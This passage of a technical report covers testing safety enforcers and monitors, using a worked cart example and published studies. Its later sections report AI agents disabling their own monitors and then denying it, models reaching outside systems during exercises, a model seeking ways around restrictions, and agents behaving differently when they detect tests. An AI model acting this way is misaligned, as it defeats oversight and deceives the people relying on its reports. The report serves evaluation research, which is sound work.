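In the first two settings, the sensor gate and both belief gates make the same decision on every trip, so running more trips would not reveal a difference. An experimenter who tested only these settings might conclude that the belief calculation adds nothing. The informed gate makes different decisions from the others only in the third setting, which has a sensor shift.

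However, this depends on the chosen numbers. With the original sensor, the informed gate would start blocking every trip once ice occurred on more than 21.8% of them. A testbed without a sensor shift could have separated the gates at 25% ice, but not at 20%. At 20% ice, a drop in the sensor's detection rate from 90% to just under 89% would have been enough to separate them.

The three settings also leave out one cell of the four-cell design described earlier, a weak sensor with the original 2% of ice. The sensor gate's fall rate in that cell is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.882 × 0.001 = 0.00388. The risk after no alarm is only 0.44%, so the informed gate again acts like the others. If the effects of the two changes added up, the fall rate with both would be 0.00672 + 0.00388 − 0.00148 = 0.0091. The actual rate is 0.0307, so most of the harm comes from the interaction between the two changes.

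The fixed belief gate does not differ from the sensor gate in any of these cells. To separate them, the experimenter would have to change the gate's design, for example by giving it two readings per trip or a different threshold.

### How many trips it would take to find this out

With a real cart, or a simulator too complex for exact calculation, the experimenter would have to count falls. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of trips per enforcer needed to tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart:

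n = [ 1.960 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.960 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To compare no enforcement with the sensor gate in the original setting, p₁ = 0.00698, p₂ = 0.00148 and p̄ = 0.00423:

n = [ 1.960 × 0.0918 + 0.842 × 0.0917 ]² / 0.0055² ≈ 2,200

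The experimenter would expect about 15 falls without enforcement and 3 with the gate. With so few falls, the formula gives only a rough estimate. The same comparison takes about 174 trips per enforcer with more ice and 757 with the weak sensor. A testbed with frequent hazards therefore needs fewer trips, but it tests the gates under different conditions.

Pairing the trips, as described earlier, helps in the original setting. When both runs of a pair use the same random numbers, the gate can prevent falls but never cause one. McNemar's test, which *Physical AI* (2026) recommends for matched trials, uses only pairs whose two runs have different outcomes. Six prevented falls and no extra ones are enough for significance (p = 0.03). About 1,440 pairs give an 80% chance of seeing at least six prevented falls.

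The experimenter could also stop early if the difference is large, using a test designed for repeated looks at the data. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) provides such a test for comparing robot controllers, and *Physical AI* reports up to 32% fewer trials.

A small test can also produce a perfect record by luck. With the weak sensor, the chance that the sensor gate gets through 100 trips without a fall is

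(1 − 0.0307)¹⁰⁰ = 0.044

or about 4%. The 95% upper bound from 100 clean trips is 2.95%, which in this case would be slightly below the true rate of 3.07%. In the original setting, even a cart without any enforcement has a 50% chance of a clean record over 100 trips. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this false certification and calculates it for tests of language models. If a model causes harm on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of finding nothing.

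### Learning about the shift from alarms

The experimenter gave the informed gate the new probabilities, but a deployed gate would have to estimate them. The safest evidence to use is the alarm rate, which can be measured without any falls.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the usual correction. For the cart it is

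estimated share of icy trips = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With more ice, alarms occur on 26% of trips, and the estimate is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%, which is correct. With the weak sensor, alarms occur on 18% of trips. A gate still set for 90% detection calculates (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 10%, half the true share. It then computes a 0.46% risk for trips with no alarm and keeps allowing them, although the true risk is 3.7%.

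More alarm data wouldn't fix this, because 10% ice with a good sensor and 20% ice with a weak one produce exactly the same alarm rate. Edwards and colleagues note that some alarm rates are incompatible with the assumed accuracy and give impossible estimates, such as a negative share of ice. An impossible estimate would be a useful warning, but at 20% ice it appears only if the sensor detects less than a tenth of the ice.

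### Learning about the shift from falls

Falls do distinguish the weak sensor from the good one, but only if the gate allows them to happen. At a rate of 0.0307 per trip, the first fall comes after 33 trips on average. A simple rule that closes the short route after one fall would eventually close it even without a shift, because the cart also falls about once in 675 trips in the original setting.

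*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) presents a slower rule, a sequential test that discards an option once the evidence against it is strong enough. For the cart, the gate keeps a score that compares the weak-sensor fall rate with the original one. Each fall adds ln(0.0307 / 0.00148) = 3.03, and each trip without a fall subtracts ln(0.9985 / 0.9693) = 0.03. The gate closes the short route when the score reaches ln(1 / 0.05) = 3.00. If the fall rate has not changed, the chance that the gate ever closes the route is at most 5%.

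The rule usually needs two falls within 105 trips. Castellano and colleagues' formula for the expected length of the test gives 48 trips. This is too low here because the formula treats the last trip as an average one, but the test always ends with a fall. Working through the possible sequences gives an expected length of about 70 trips, with an expected 2.1 falls.

This assumes the count starts when the sensor weakens. After 1,000 trips in the original conditions, the score would be around −25, and closing the route would take about 460 more trips and 14 falls. The gate could avoid this by never letting the score drop below zero, but then the 5% limit on needless closures would no longer hold.

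Once the gate has closed the short route, it gets no more evidence about it, so it will keep blocking even if the ice melts or someone repairs the sensor. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, study this kind of one-sided feedback, where you can only find out whether an apple is bad by biting it. They give the example of a spam filter, whose users rarely look in the spam folder and so don't correct its mistakes there. They prove that learning is still possible when one rule from a suitable set is always right, but the number of mistakes can grow roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. With full feedback, it stays below a fixed limit.

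The cart's feedback is even poorer, since an icy trip ends in a fall only 30% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of a fall after no alarm is below 1% takes 299 short trips without a fall. If the gate selects the short route on one in 50 trips without an alarm, it takes nearly 15,000 trips without an alarm to collect them. If the sensor is still weak, the trial ends in a fall after an average of 27 short trips.

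Similar drawbacks appear in larger environments. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a shield that learns its model of the environment while running. In most environments, it had about as many violations during training as a shield with the true model. But the results show a need to explore states the shield does not allow, and updates to the shield sometimes lowered the reward for a while.

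A better signal would reduce the expected number of falls. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts its threshold using errors in its own safety predictions, so it can become more cautious before anything fails. The cart might use a record of wheel slip in the same way. If the wheels slip on every icy trip, the first slip after the sensor weakens comes after 10 trips on average, and only 0.3 falls are expected by then.

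### Allowing for a weak sensor in advance

The gate could instead be built from the start for a sensor that may be worse than measured. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds shields that use a range for each sensor probability and allow an action only if it is safe enough under the worst values in the range. In the paper's two-state example, the probability of the safe state after one reading is between 0.54 and 0.87, and the shield uses 0.54.

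Suppose a cautious gate is given the true share of icy trips but only a range for the sensor's detection rate, from 50% to 90%. In the original setting, its worst-case risk when the sensor raises no alarm is 0.44%, so it makes the same decisions as the other gates. With the weak sensor, it blocks every short trip, as the informed gate does. But it also blocks every short trip when there is more ice and the sensor works well, and so loses 2.96 points per trip.

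Scarbro and Mangal compute their ranges from labelled data. If the sensor detected ice on 90 of 100 icy test trips, the 95% range for its detection rate would be 82% to 95%. At 20% ice, the lower end gives a risk of 1.5% after no alarm, so the gate would still block those trips. With the same 90% detection rate, narrowing the range enough to allow them would take about 2,800 icy test trips. Even then, the range would apply only to the sensor's detection rate during the test and would not cover a later drop to 50%.

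Their simulations show a similar tradeoff between failures and blocked runs. They compared the cautious shield with one that treats the estimated sensor probabilities as exact, using the threshold that gave each shield the fewest failures. On an aircraft-taxiing task, the cautious shield cut failures from 35.5% to 25.5% of runs, but runs in which the shield blocked every action rose from 15.5% to 21.5%. On a grid with obstacles, failures fell from 16% to 6%, but blocked runs rose from 52% to 80%. The share of runs that finished safely therefore rose from 49% to 53% on the taxiing task and fell from 32% to 14% on the grid.

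## What testbed results say about deployed systems

The cart's fall rates are exact because the example's designer chose every probability, which nobody can do for a real delivery cart. Real roads also have dangers that the example leaves out. How much these differences matter depends on the claim. Showing that an enforcer fails under a stated condition takes little evidence. Showing that one enforcer beats another across a class of environments takes more, and showing that an enforcer will keep a deployed system safe takes far more.

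### What each claim requires

A claim that a defence fails under a given condition needs a reproducible failure and a check that the condition caused it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) provides an example. Its enforcer hides risky tools, such as those that send email or transfer money, until the task needs them and a record shows the required authorisation. In the benchmark, this stopped attackers from triggering the hidden tools through text planted in emails or files, but the defence failed when planted text could change the authorisation record. Engineers can check whether their own system has this weakness without knowing how often attacks occur.

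To claim that one enforcer beats another across a class of environments, an experimenter needs many environments. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true advantage between environments, and τ the standard deviation of the measured advantage between paired episodes in the same environment. With n pairs of episodes in each of m environments, the average advantage has a standard error of

√( σ²/m + τ²/(mn) )

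If σ is 5 percentage points and there are four environments, the standard error can't fall below 2.5 points, however many episodes the experimenter runs. Reducing it to 1 point takes at least 25 environments. The formula also requires a random sample from the class, but researchers usually pick convenient environments. Results can vary widely between environments. For example, Scarbro and Mangal's cautious shield raised the share of runs that finished safely on the taxiing task but more than halved it on the grid.

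A claim about a deployed system also needs to account for how often each condition c occurs there:

risk = Σ P(c) × P(violation | c)

A testbed can estimate how often a system fails when a hazard occurs, but not how often hazards occur in deployment. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) show how much that frequency matters for the chat model Claude 3 Haiku. They multiply the share of a benchmark's harmful requests that the model didn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations.

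| Kind of request | Not refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.90% |

The last column is recalculated because the published figures for violence (1.15%) and sexual content (0.12%) don't equal the product of the other two columns. The products differ by a factor of about 800, although the benchmark rates differ only by a factor of nine. Even the corrected products depend on the assumption that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's.

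A testbed will omit some of the conditions that a deployed system encounters. Suppose these make up a share u of everything the system encounters, and the violation rate in the remaining conditions is r. The overall violation rate then lies between (1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u. With r = 0.1% and u = 1%, the upper limit is about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from untested conditions. Running more episodes in the same testbed can't lower this limit.

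### Why a failure is usually stronger evidence than a success

A small environment is usually easier for an enforcer than the real world. It has few variables, its records are accurate, and its designer knows what the hazard is. An enforcer that fails there will probably fail in harder conditions too, but success shows only that it can handle an easy case.

Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all candidate enforcers would fail in deployment. A testbed fails half of these and 5% of the enforcers that would have worked. After a failed test, the probability that an enforcer would fail in deployment rises from 50% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025) = 91%. After a passed test, it falls only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.475) = 34%.

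This asymmetry disappears if the testbed is harsher than deployment. If the testbed also fails 40% of the good enforcers, a failed test raises the probability that an enforcer is bad only to 56%. A testbed can be too harsh because it lacks a sensor that the deployed enforcer would have, or because the simulator behaves in ways that real physics doesn't, as Kwon and colleagues' simulator did at low damping. The tested component may also be weaker than the deployed one. In Ray's paired test, for example, the smaller judges failed, but the largest was nearly always right.

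Whether a language-model agent fails can also depend on whether it is in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It also simulated similar situations. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only when they correctly described the environment as a simulation in their written reasoning. The automated tester was also trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises caution about the absolute rates and about using them to rank the models precisely.

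### The case for controlled analogues

AI researchers can't test some safety methods directly, because a dangerous plan may look harmless to the people judging it, or a real failure may be too harmful to allow even once. They can instead test a method on a problem that resembles the real one but has a known answer, much as aerospace engineers test rocket parts in wind tunnels and vacuum chambers before a launch. For example, one team can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether another team finds it.

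In a testbed with a hidden hazard, the experimenter has ground truth that the enforcer lacks. The experiment then measures whether a safety method works, which is easier to grade than whether a particular advanced system is safe.

The main objection to comparing testbeds with wind tunnels is that wind tunnels rely on known scaling laws. Engineers know which combinations of speed, size and viscosity must match for the airflow around a small model to predict the airflow around a full-size aircraft. Nobody knows the equivalent for enforcers, so we can't say which properties a 49-cell grid must share with a company's file system for results to carry over. A method can also exploit accidental features of the testbed. If every planted behaviour has a short, simple trigger, a search for short triggers will score well but may miss misbehaviour that arose in some other way. An agent may also behave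 differently because it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with air in a wind tunnel.

Varying everything that the analogy doesn't depend on makes accidental features harder to exploit. Researchers can also check whether results transfer between analogues. With ten analogues, they could use nine to predict how the enforcers will rank on the tenth, and repeat this for each one. If the predictions fail even between small environments, researchers have little reason to trust them for a deployed system. Controlled analogues are much better for rejecting weak methods than for certifying good ones, because a deployed system may differ from all ten even if the predictions succeed.

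### Hazards nobody listed

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk they test. They found that 170 (81%) test only known risks that the designers defined in advance. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate. Only five cover well-documented machine-learning problems that safety tests often omit, such as distribution shift, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. They found blind spots disclosed for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks.

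Many of the benchmarks also measure risk crudely. In 166 of them, the main or only measure is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels. Another limit for comparing enforcers is that 143 use isolated single exchanges, which can't show how a controller reacts to a block. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. Their review covers AI safety benchmarks in general, so the shares may differ for testbeds built for enforcers.

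One proposal is to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and add a safety margin, as engineers do when they multiply an expected load by a safety factor. But the raw failure rate may be higher than the rate in deployment if the experimenter has made dangerous conditions more common or used an adversarial controller. If the test had no violations, multiplying the failure rate by a safety factor still gives zero, so the factor should be applied to the upper confidence bound on that rate.

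Large companies with extensive test suites have missed hazards as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for ways around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company paused internal access to the model after observing it in use.

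Anthropic reports a similar gap. Before the incidents, it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The lack of a permitted solution is easy to reproduce in a small testbed. Most of the environments described so far have a safe route to the goal, so they don't show what a controller does when there isn't one. Closing the cart's long route, for example, would show whether the controller gives up or keeps trying the ice.

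### Wrong abstractions and shared faults

An enforcer can miss a danger if its designers have it judge each action separately. OpenAI found that its long-running model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It responded by adding a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. A testbed that labels each action separately would count every step of such a sequence as safe. The problem is broader than the Markov assumption discussed earlier, because even an enforcer with a full record can fail if it never considers the combined effect of the actions.

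A more realistic environment doesn't necessarily give better evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that realistic images can conceal a simulator's errors in physics and causation. For a test of braking on ice, a plain grid with accurate stopping distances is better evidence than a convincing video with inaccurate ones.

Shared faults undermine an enforcer because they cause it to fail at the same time as the controller. Suppose a controller proposes a dangerous action in 2% of episodes and the enforcer misses 5% of these, so violations occur in 0.1% of episodes. Then suppose that in another 1% of episodes, a dirty camera causes the controller to propose a dangerous action and the enforcer to allow it. The violation rate rises to about 1.1%, although the enforcer works as well as before when the camera is clean.

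Wang and colleagues warn that a model that both predicts the future and evaluates actions can make the same error in both roles, because the two share data and internal representations. The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues is consistent with this, since the filter that read the planner's latent state missed far more block hazards than the filter with a separate network.

In one of the real incidents, the shared input was the controller's own reasoning. Anthropic ran an offline monitor, which reviews records after the fact, on the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't described it in its reasoning. Running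 the monitor both with and without the reasoning would probably have caught both cases, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

An experimenter can test for shared faults with four conditions: no fault, a fault only in the controller's input, a fault only in the enforcer's input, and the same fault in both. A testbed that gives the controller perfect information and adds noise only to the enforcer's input leaves out the shared fault, which is the most dangerous condition.

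### Tuning to the benchmark

Designers can also fit an enforcer to a benchmark without intending to. Suppose they test 20 versions, each on 200 fresh episodes, and every version has a true violation rate of 2%. There is about an 85% chance that at least one version will have no more than one violation, an observed rate of 0.5% or less. If they publish only that version's result, the reported violation rate will be at most a quarter of the true rate.

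Fixed test cases make this worse because designers can test against them repeatedly. Yu and colleagues found that 186 of the 210 benchmarks use fixed, predefined data. Using a program to generate new environments helps, but designers can still tune an enforcer to patterns in those environments, such as a hazard that always appears near the goal. Having another team write the generator for the final test reduces this risk.

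### Controllers that behave differently when tested

A controller may be able to recognise a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers agents whose actions depend partly on whether they detect one. An agent that is always safe and an agent that is safe only during tests can have identical test records. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish them as long as the agent can recognise the tests.

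Santos-Grueiro proves that the difference between an agent's behaviour in tests and in deployment is limited by how much information it has about which one it is in. A simple version uses the total variation distance from the section on hidden hazards. Let C₁ and C₂ be the probability distributions of the available cues in tests and in deployment. If the tasks are otherwise the same,

| violation rate in deployment − violation rate in tests | ≤ TV(C₁, C₂)

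For example, suppose a phrase appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real sessions, so TV is 0.2. An agent that causes a violation whenever the phrase is missing does so in 40% of tests and 60% of real sessions, a difference of 20 percentage points. With 25 independent cues of this strength, an agent that guesses the setting from the majority of cues is right 85% of the time. If it causes a violation whenever it concludes that the session is real, it does so in about 15% of tests and 85% of real sessions, and TV rises to about 0.69. Weak cues add up, so long sessions give an agent more opportunity to behave differently in tests and deployment. An agent would need cues that occur only in deployment to have a violation rate of exactly zero in tests and a higher one in deployment.

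Training can reduce an agent's access to such cues. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, this training reduced failures that depended on the setting, without a measurable loss of usefulness. But the cues sometimes remained detectable inside the model, and in some cases the failures returned when the training pressure increased.

An agent might behave worse in deployment than in tests, but the reverse is also possible. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they described the environment as simulated in their reasoning.

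An enforcer that uses a worst-case calculation like Baheri and Wei's avoids this problem if its model of the environment is right, because the calculation covers every possible controller, including one that behaves well until deployment. An enforcer that relies on a judge with an estimated miss rate still has the problem, because a controller could wait until deployment to take the actions that are hardest to detect.

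### Enforcers within the controller's reach

In most testbeds, the enforcer is a fixed function outside the environment, so the agent's actions can't change it. Deployed agents that write and run code may be able to alter the software that monitors them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two such cases from internal coding jobs in October 2026. One agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI reported several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

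When an agent disables its enforcer, the cause matters less than the fact that the action was possible. An experimenter can test for this by adding the enforcer's status to the environment's state and including ordinary tasks that could switch it off, such as cleaning up a configuration file. Such an action can greatly weaken a safety guarantee. In Baheri and Wei's grid, a single permitted action that disabled the shield would raise the true worst-case risk from 0.9% to nearly 100%.

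The boundary of the test environment can fail too. In all four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The list of an action's possible effects was therefore incomplete, because a command that would be harmless in a closed sandbox could reach a real system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports further configuration errors that models used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The company has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

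Agents can also get around an enforcer that is working as intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around limits on the data or web pages it could reach. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. The equivalent in a testbed is a second route to the forbidden result, one that the enforcer's rule doesn't cover.

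### An audit of a deployed marketing agent

Cong and colleagues compared their benchmark, LatentRiskBench, with four weeks of records from a marketing assistant at an online retailer. The assistant drafts promotional text, reads customer data, prepares email campaigns and sends drafts to a marketing platform. It completed 92% of its tasks, and 8% of outcomes violated company policy. But when the benchmark's auditor reconstructed the events before each final action, the residual risk was 61%.

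The 8% counts violations in the outcome, while the 61% counts final actions that would violate policy given the steps before them. Cong and colleagues give the example of a campaign draft that contains restricted information but hasn't been sent. Such a draft is dangerous, but it may never cause harm if somebody corrects it before it is sent.

The 61% residual risk is a share of risky cases only, so it doesn't mean that most of the assistant's work was unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 tasks were risky, for example, 61% of the risky ones would be 6.1% of all tasks. Cong and colleagues don't report how many cases the audit included, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

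The audit only weakly validates the benchmark because the two aren't independent. They use the same auditor and the same family of policies, so a systematic error in the auditor or the policies would affect both results. An earlier manual audit of a marketing agent of this kind inspired the benchmark, whose 40 online-retail cases come from refined logs of a real deployment. Agreement between the benchmark and the audit is therefore less surprising than it would be for an unrelated company.

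As a check, Cong and colleagues replayed each flagged action in a sandbox and counted it only if fixed rules confirmed a violation. This removes some false alarms, but the replay starts from the auditor's reconstruction of events. If the auditor wrongly concluded that a draft contained internal prices, the replay would contain the same mistake. Replaying only flagged actions also can't reveal violations that the auditor missed. The human labels they report cover the benchmark's cases, not the four weeks of records.

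The audit provides evidence that dangers of this kind occur in real work as well as in constructed cases. It can't confirm the benchmark's ranking of guardrails, because the researchers worked from records and didn't use the verdicts to block the live agent. The advantage of reconstructing earlier events was also smaller in the audit, at 0.49 compared with 0.85 on the benchmark's online-retail cases. This could be because the danger is better hidden in the constructed cases than in real ones, or because the two sets contain different mixes of cases.

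A stronger check would be to have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged actions without knowing the auditor's verdicts. If they found no violations among 150 unflagged actions, we could be 95% confident that at most 2% of unflagged actions are violations the auditor missed.

### What would count as validation

One useful test is to run existing safeguards on real incidents. Anthropic did this for three of its four incidents, using the offline monitor and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding tool.

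| Model in the incident | Actions the classifier would have blocked | Result with the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught |

The two safeguards failed on different incidents, so a test on any one of the three incidents would have given a misleading comparison. Another set of classifiers, which block cyberattacks, would have stopped all three. But they would have triggered on the instructions for the exercise, before the model did anything wrong, so they would have blocked a legitimate exercise too. Three incidents are also far too few to estimate a detection rate.

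OpenAI comes closer to connecting tests with deployment. It built new tests from the failures of its long-running model and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. However, the company changed the model's training, the monitoring and the user controls together, so the improvement can't be credited to the monitor alone. The replayed cases may also favour safeguards designed in response to such failures.

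In Kim and colleagues' robotics experiments, filters that used only colour images failed both in a simulated vehicle and on a physical arm, while those trained with infrared images worked in both. The effect had the same direction in simulation and reality, but because the tasks were different, this doesn't show whether a simulation can predict actual failure rates. To test that, researchers would have to simulate the arm's hotplate task, predict how often the robot will lift the pan with each filter, and then run the robot from the same starting temperatures.

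To validate a testbed, researchers should start by recording predictions before deployment. They would measure how often each condition occurs in the real system, weight the testbed results by those frequencies, and predict each enforcer's violation rate. People who don't know the predictions would then judge the real outcomes by a separate method. For example, if the predicted rate is 0.5%, about 10 violations should occur in 2,000 sessions. If there are 25, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because chance alone would produce 25 or more less than once in 10,000 such trials.

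Predicting the ranking is easier, but the prediction is meaningful only with several enforcers. A random guess at the order is right one time in six with three enforcers and one time in 120 with five.

Developers can first run the enforcers silently alongside a live system and record what each would have blocked. This compares detection on the controller's real proposals without disrupting anyone's work, but it can't show how the controller would react to a block. To measure that, developers could randomly assign sessions to one of two enforcers that both meet a minimum safety standard. If the true violation rates are 1% and 2%, they would need about 2,300 sessions per enforcer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
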